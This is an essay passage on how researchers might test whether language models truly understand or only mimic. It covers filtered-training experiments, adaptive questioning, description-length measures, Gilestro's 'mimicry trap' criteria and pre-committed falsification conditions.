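In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed about 97 per cent of the material on Rust, a programming language, and later restored it. The model was slower to learn Rust's terms, but it began to catch up after seeing only a few per cent of the Rust text that a normally trained model had needed to reach the same level.

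This is hard to explain if knowing Rust means storing passages of Rust, since the model would then need roughly as many passages as before. It seems to have learned most of what it needed from other text, presumably including other programming languages. But the result doesn't show whether the model has a patchwork of heuristics or a world model, because heuristics for one programming language often work in another. The training data also included a little Rust from the start.

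A failure after filtering can be misleading too. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied a very small model (11.5 million parameters) and found that filtering can remove a rare rule from what a model learns without deleting any examples of the rule. If a model trained without medical text fails a biology question, the filtering may have changed how it learned biology. A fair experiment therefore needs a second model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed instead.

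### Judges who look for gaps

Training a large model again for every question is too expensive, and outsiders can't do it with the leading commercial models at all. They can choose better questions, however. Shieber's proof assumed that judges pick their conversations at random, but random questions are a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails only on a type of question that makes up one in 10,000, a judge who asks 1,000 random questions has less than a 10 per cent chance of meeting it:

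$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

An adaptive judge uses each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a model adds short numbers correctly but fails above some unknown length between 1 and 1,024 digits. A judge who halves the remaining range each time can find the limit in ten steps, although she should ask several questions at each step in case the model makes occasional errors. Choi points out that one question beyond the stored range is enough to expose a lookup table, but nobody knows where a web-trained model's stored range ends.

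A good judge can still guess which heuristic might explain an answer and look for a case where that heuristic fails. Suppose a model says that a full, sealed jar of water will crack in a freezer. The judge then asks about a jar of melted wax, which shrinks as it hardens, and a jar of an invented liquid that expands only below −40 °C, much colder than an ordinary freezer. A model that associates freezers with cracked jars will get both wrong. If the model gets both right, she can ask which of the three jars would be safe in Antarctica in winter.

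A determined judge will eventually find mistakes in people too, so she should ask people as many questions as she asks the model and compare how the mistakes are distributed. If one of the model's errors lets her predict the next twenty, she has probably found where a heuristic fails. Another language model would be a cheaper judge, but if it learned from similar text, it may overlook the same unusual questions as the model it is testing.

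### How short is the shortest description?

Another approach is to measure how compactly someone can describe what a network does. A description has two parts, a rule and a list of exceptions:

$$L = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{exceptions})$$

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A plain list of the answers takes about 76,000 bits, because each answer is one of 199 possibilities. If a network gets 9,500 of the sums right, we can describe its behaviour as ordinary addition with 500 exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes roughly 10,500 bits, with about 13 bits each to identify the sum and about 8 to give the wrong answer. But if the 500 errors all involve the same five pairs of last digits, and the network always gets the last digit wrong in the same way, a few dozen bits can replace the list. In that case, the network probably uses a general method with five wrong entries in its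 table of last digits.

A complete table of sums gives the same answers as addition, so researchers can't tell the two apart by behaviour alone. They have to look at how the network's storage grows as they train it on a larger range of numbers. For numbers up to 999, a table needs about 11 million bits, while the school method needs no more than it did for a smaller range. A patchwork needs an amount somewhere in between.

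The idea is harder to apply to language models because no procedure can find the shortest description in every case. Any description researchers find gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. A short description is good evidence of a general method, but researchers may have only a long one because they haven't found the rule yet.

Choi puts language models in the same class as the school method of multiplication, because a finished model's size stays fixed while the number of different outputs it can produce keeps growing. That classification supports a claim about understanding only if the model's answers stay correct as the problems get longer, which critics doubt. So models still need to be tested on longer problems.

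### Saying beforehand what would count

These tests cannot settle the question if people decide what a result means only after seeing it. *Natural Ungrokking* fixed its thresholds and predicted the direction of each effect in advance, then reported the failed predictions along with the successful ones. Gilestro wants people who argue about machine intelligence to do the same.

In the "mimicry trap" Gilestro describes, someone is convinced that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When such a being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the person reclassifies it as imitation and keeps the conviction. Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772, eighteen prominent citizens questioned her before they would attest that she had written her own poems. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced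 a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything in the AI debate.

He offers seven tests for recognizing the trap. Failing any one of the first three is enough to diagnose it. The other four count only when someone makes the same move repeatedly, since a single complaint about, say, contamination may be fair.

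| Test | Sign of the trap |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No result would change the person's mind |
| Invisible absence | The machine supposedly lacks something that nobody could observe |
| Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the machine is, whatever it does |
| Consistency | People don't have to meet the same standard |
| Goal-posts | The person drops each criterion once a machine meets it |
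| Mechanism | The person dismisses good performance because of how the machine works |
| Contamination | Training disqualifies a machine, but education doesn't disqualify a person |

To apply the main test, Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving until they match experts on new tasks and have much more sophisticated internal representations. Sceptics then have to say at what point they would admit that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer has to be measurable and count as evidence of intelligence in people and animals too, and they have to commit to it before the results arrive.

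Sceptics can say in advance what evidence would change their minds. A critic might agree to give up the retrieval and patchwork hypotheses for board games if a model playing games invented that week makes no more illegal moves than people who read the same rules. McCoy and colleagues similarly made predictions about GPT-4 that could have turned out wrong.

Gilestro's tests can also lead to a conclusion too quickly. He criticizes a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues for describing language models' performance as an illusion of knowledge. The six models in the study agreed with experts on the credibility of news sources 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. Gilestro is right that the description looks like a double standard, but a model could agree with the experts because it has read their opinions of well-known newspapers. Loru and colleagues therefore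 had good reason to ask how the models reached their answers, and an experiment with invented newspapers could help answer that question.

We also shouldn't expect a purely conceptual claim, such as Feser's about symbols and meaning, to be falsifiable. No experiment will refute it, just as no survey will find a married bachelor, so we have to judge it by the reasons he gives. He would be at fault only if he presented it as a finding from tests of language models.

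### What should change a defender's mind?

Defenders can also explain away unwelcome results by saying that the prompt was bad, the next model will do better, or people make mistakes too. Each reply is sometimes correct, but a defender who has one for every failure is in the same position as a critic who calls every success a trick. Gilestro himself says the useful question now is which failures should make us less willing to credit these systems with intelligence.

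At least three results would count strongly against a world model of a particular subject:

- **The old rule wins.** The model can state an altered rule correctly and apply it in simple cases, but keeps answering by the old rule in harder ones, while people who pass the same check don't.
- **Related answers don't follow.** Researchers change the internal activity that supposedly represents a fact, and one answer changes while others that depend on the same fact stay as they were.
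- **The ability depends on near-copies.** When researchers remove the training passages that most resemble the test questions, the ability disappears. Removing the same amount of other text on the subject makes little difference.

The defender needs to choose numbers as well. For the invented board game, she might agree to drop the claim of an integrated world model if the system makes illegal moves more than twice as often as people do, and to drop even the claim of a partial one if its rate is close to that of random play. She should also say how many prompts the researchers must try, so that nobody can later blame a failure on the wording.

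A failure of this kind would show that a model doesn't understand the game, though it may still understand other things. Similarly, a model that plays the new game well may still have no useful picture of how a kitchen works.

### Questions that experiments can't settle

Experiments can show how a model produces an answer, how far its abilities extend beyond its training text, and how often they fail. Two people could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether the model is intelligent, because they mean different things by "intelligent".

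People might disagree about whether intelligence depends on the process that produces behavior, as Block's psychologism holds. Experiments on mechanisms can show those who accept this view which description fits, but they can't establish that the process should matter to someone who cares only about performance.

They might also disagree about whether origin matters. Gilestro imagines finding one of today's language models on an alien space probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no record of how anyone made it. He expects many people to think it more likely to be intelligent than the same model from a company in California. They would have some reason to, because knowing that engineers trained a model on human text is evidence about how it works. But that evidence should matter less as we learn more from looking inside the model. A person who knew exactly how both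 models worked and still called only the alien one intelligent would be making origin part of the definition of intelligence.

If someone believes that intelligence requires a hidden essence with no effect on behaviour or mechanism, every experimental result is equally likely with or without that essence, as with the chess question in the table. By Bayes' rule, no experiment can then change anyone's confidence in it. Gilestro concludes that such an essence serves only to preserve a verdict people had already reached.

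Other demands are easier to turn into tests. Gupta and Pruthi borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that understanding a theory means understanding the problem it was meant to solve. Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. People may disagree about whether that person understands the theory, but anyone who accepts Popper's condition can test whether a model meets it, for example by giving the model new observations and asking it which parts of the theory are still needed.

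Grounding is partly a matter of definition and partly open to experiment. Some philosophers say that a word has meaning only for a system that connects it to perception and action. Researchers could compare a text-only model with one that also learns from cameras and a robot arm, and see whether the second is better at predicting what happens when a cup tips over. If it isn't, a philosopher can still insist that only the second model means anything by "cup", but her claim would then rest on her definition of meaning and would not explain any difference in what the models can do.
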